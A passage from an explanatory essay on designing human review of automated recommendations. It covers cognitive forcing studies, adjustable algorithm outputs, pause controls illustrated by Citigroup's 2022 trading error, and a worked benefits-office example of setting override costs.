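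Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, but said they were almost as willing to use them often (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78). An employer that chose a design by user satisfaction could easily pick one that lets more errors through.

Later studies give mixed support. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plan for a piece of writing. Asking them about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Asking how the result would change if a key step were different worked less well, though users thought it more helpful. The researchers warn that combining the two kinds of question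 may not help and could do harm.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that giving people only part of an explanation, so that they had to work out the rest, reduced over-reliance less than giving them a full one. In a study described in *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often and found the AI less helpful. Whether agreeing less often is an improvement depends on how often the AI was right.

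*Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) sorts useful friction by purpose: helping people resist an impulse, interrupting habits, prompting people to act, or slowing them down so that they explore. For example, X (formerly Twitter) tries to curb impulsive sharing by asking users to read an article before they share it.

La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, focus on decision-support software. Such software can add friction by making people think first, offering several answers with confidence scores, arguing for opposing answers or showing similar past cases. They warn that making people think first may backfire when time is short, and that excessive or badly designed friction can frustrate people or lose its effect as they get used to it. These classifications help a designer choose a type of friction, but not decide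 how much to use.

### Letting people adjust the answer

Some systems let people change a recommendation slightly instead of accepting or rejecting it. A manager who distrusts a sales forecast of 500 units can enter 480. This should make people more willing to use the system, because they keep some control.

The idea grew out of research on algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and in 2018 that they used it more if they could make small corrections. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) then tested how such corrections affect accuracy.

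In one study, 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how US school pupils had ranked in a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100. They chose whether to get recommendations from an algorithm or from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Those who had to submit the recommendation unchanged chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and those who could adjust it chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often.

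Participants who could adjust the recommendations did so 63% of the time and made them slightly worse. Their predictions were off by 18.0 points on average, compared with 17.4 for people who could not make changes. They also adjusted the least accurate recommendations less often than the others (60% compared with 64%), and by smaller amounts.

Sele and Chugunova conclude, in a summary on the Oxford law faculty's blog, that people failed to act as an emergency brake. But the participants had only the information the algorithm had already used, so they couldn't have known if a pupil did far better than her profile suggested. A teacher who knew the pupil might well have made useful corrections.

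Allowing adjustments can still reduce overall error if it persuades people to use a system that is much better than their own judgement. As a rough illustration, suppose that allowing changes raises use of an algorithm from 66% to 73% and its average error from 17.4 to 18.0, as in the experiment. If everyone else relies on their own judgement, the group's average error falls only if those judgements are off by more than about 24 points on average.

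An employer could let reviewers make small changes freely and ask for a reason for large ones. This would limit the harm from unnecessary changes, but it would make the biggest errors the hardest to correct. This rule therefore suits work where reviewers have little information that the system lacks.

### Easy to pause, harder to release

When an action is hard to undo, a designer can make it easy to pause and harder to resume. On Toyota's production lines, a worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to call for help without first proving that something is wrong. The line stops if the team cannot fix the problem in time.

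Citigroup's systems had automatic pauses of this kind. The algorithm that carried out the mistaken order sold the shares in small portions over the day. Other controls suspended sales of a stock under conditions such as a large change in its price, and only a separate desk could release the suspended orders. On the day of the error, these controls suspended 242 of the 284 orders that had reached the algorithm, worth $163 billion.

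The software also sent 284 alerts about unusually large orders to staff covering for absent colleagues. The staff did not pass the alerts on, so the alerts had no effect. The suspensions worked better because they took effect without anyone having to notice a problem.

Cancelling the order was harder. The trader noticed a problem at 09:07, found the error and cancelled the order at 09:10:30 "after several attempts". A firm that relies on people to stop a system should measure how long they take, ideally in a drill.

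Pauses can also interrupt sound decisions. In March 2020, when markets were unusually volatile, Citigroup raised its limit for suspending an order from a 5% price change to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new limit until after the 2022 error. The old limit would have suspended more of the orders involved. A temporary change to a safeguard should therefore have an end date. Pausing is also the wrong default when waiting is dangerous, as it was in Philadelphia, where a near-hard stop delayed treatment for some patients.

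### Setting the cost in one office

The right cost of overriding depends on how skilled the reviewers are, how easily a decision can be reversed and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a benefits office uses a system that reviews 10,000 claims a year. It recommends stopping 1,000 and continuing to pay the other 9,000. Of these recommendations, 100 of the "stop" ones and 180 of the "pay" ones are wrong. Wrongly stopping a claim does £2,000 of harm, because people fall behind on their rent. Wrongly paying one costs £300, because the office recovers most of the money.

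The office tests different override costs on randomly chosen officials, and experts check a sample of the cases without seeing the system's output. The table shows the results scaled up to a year. Its last column shows the loss if wrongly stopping a claim did only £500 of harm.

| Recommendation and override cost | Errors caught | Mistaken overrides | Remaining loss (£2,000 harm) | Remaining loss (£500 harm) |
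|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop: no reviewer | 0 of 100 | 0 | £200,000 | £50,000 |
| Stop: one click | 70 of 100 | 130 | £99,000 | £54,000 |
| Stop: written reason | 50 of 100 | 25 | £107,500 | £32,500 |
| Pay: no reviewer | 0 of 180 | 0 | £54,000 | £54,000 |
| Pay: one click | 40 of 180 | 60 | £162,000 | £72,000 |
| Pay: second official's approval | 28 of 180 | 2 | £49,600 | £46,600 |

When the harm is £2,000, officials should be able to override a "stop" recommendation with one click. Most of their overrides are mistaken (130 of 200), but each missed error does nearly seven times as much harm as a mistaken override. For "pay" recommendations, a mistaken override does more harm than a missed error, and one-click overriding loses three times as much as having no reviewer. Requiring a second official's approval reduces the loss to slightly less than with no reviewer. These results agree with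 the threshold formula, under which officials should override "stop" if they see more than a 13% chance that it is wrong, but "pay" only if they see more than an 87% chance.

Now suppose the office gives claimants two weeks' notice before it stops their payments, and lets any official pause the process with one click. Many claimants would report a mistake in time, so the average harm from wrongly stopping a claim might fall to £500. Asking for a written reason to override "stop" then becomes the best choice, and one-click overriding is worse than no review.

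The notice period matters far more than whether an override takes a click or a written paragraph. With the best override cost for each recommendation, it reduces the total loss by £69,500, from £148,600 to £79,100, whereas requiring a click instead of a written reason saved only £8,500. However, the office would have to pay each rightly stopped claim for another two weeks, so the notice period is worthwhile only if those payments come to less than about £77 per claim.

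These settings suit the officials who took part in the trial. Suppose a less experienced team, able to override "stop" with one click, caught only 30 errors and made 200 mistaken overrides. At £2,000 for each claim wrongly stopped, the loss would be £200,000, the same as without any reviewers. The office would have to test separately how this team performs when overriding requires a written reason. It could also test asking officials for a reason whether they accept or override, an approach that led students to accept fewer flawed suggestions. Whatever it chooses, the office should use the errors that officials catch to correct the underlying rules.

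The office should repeat the trial when the system changes. Suppose an update cut the number of wrong "stop" recommendations from 100 to 40, and officials still caught the same share of errors and made mistaken overrides at the same rate. The loss would be about £66,000 with one-click overriding and about £48,000 with a required written reason. Requiring a reason would then be better even without the notice period, because officials would have fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct recommendations to override by mistake.
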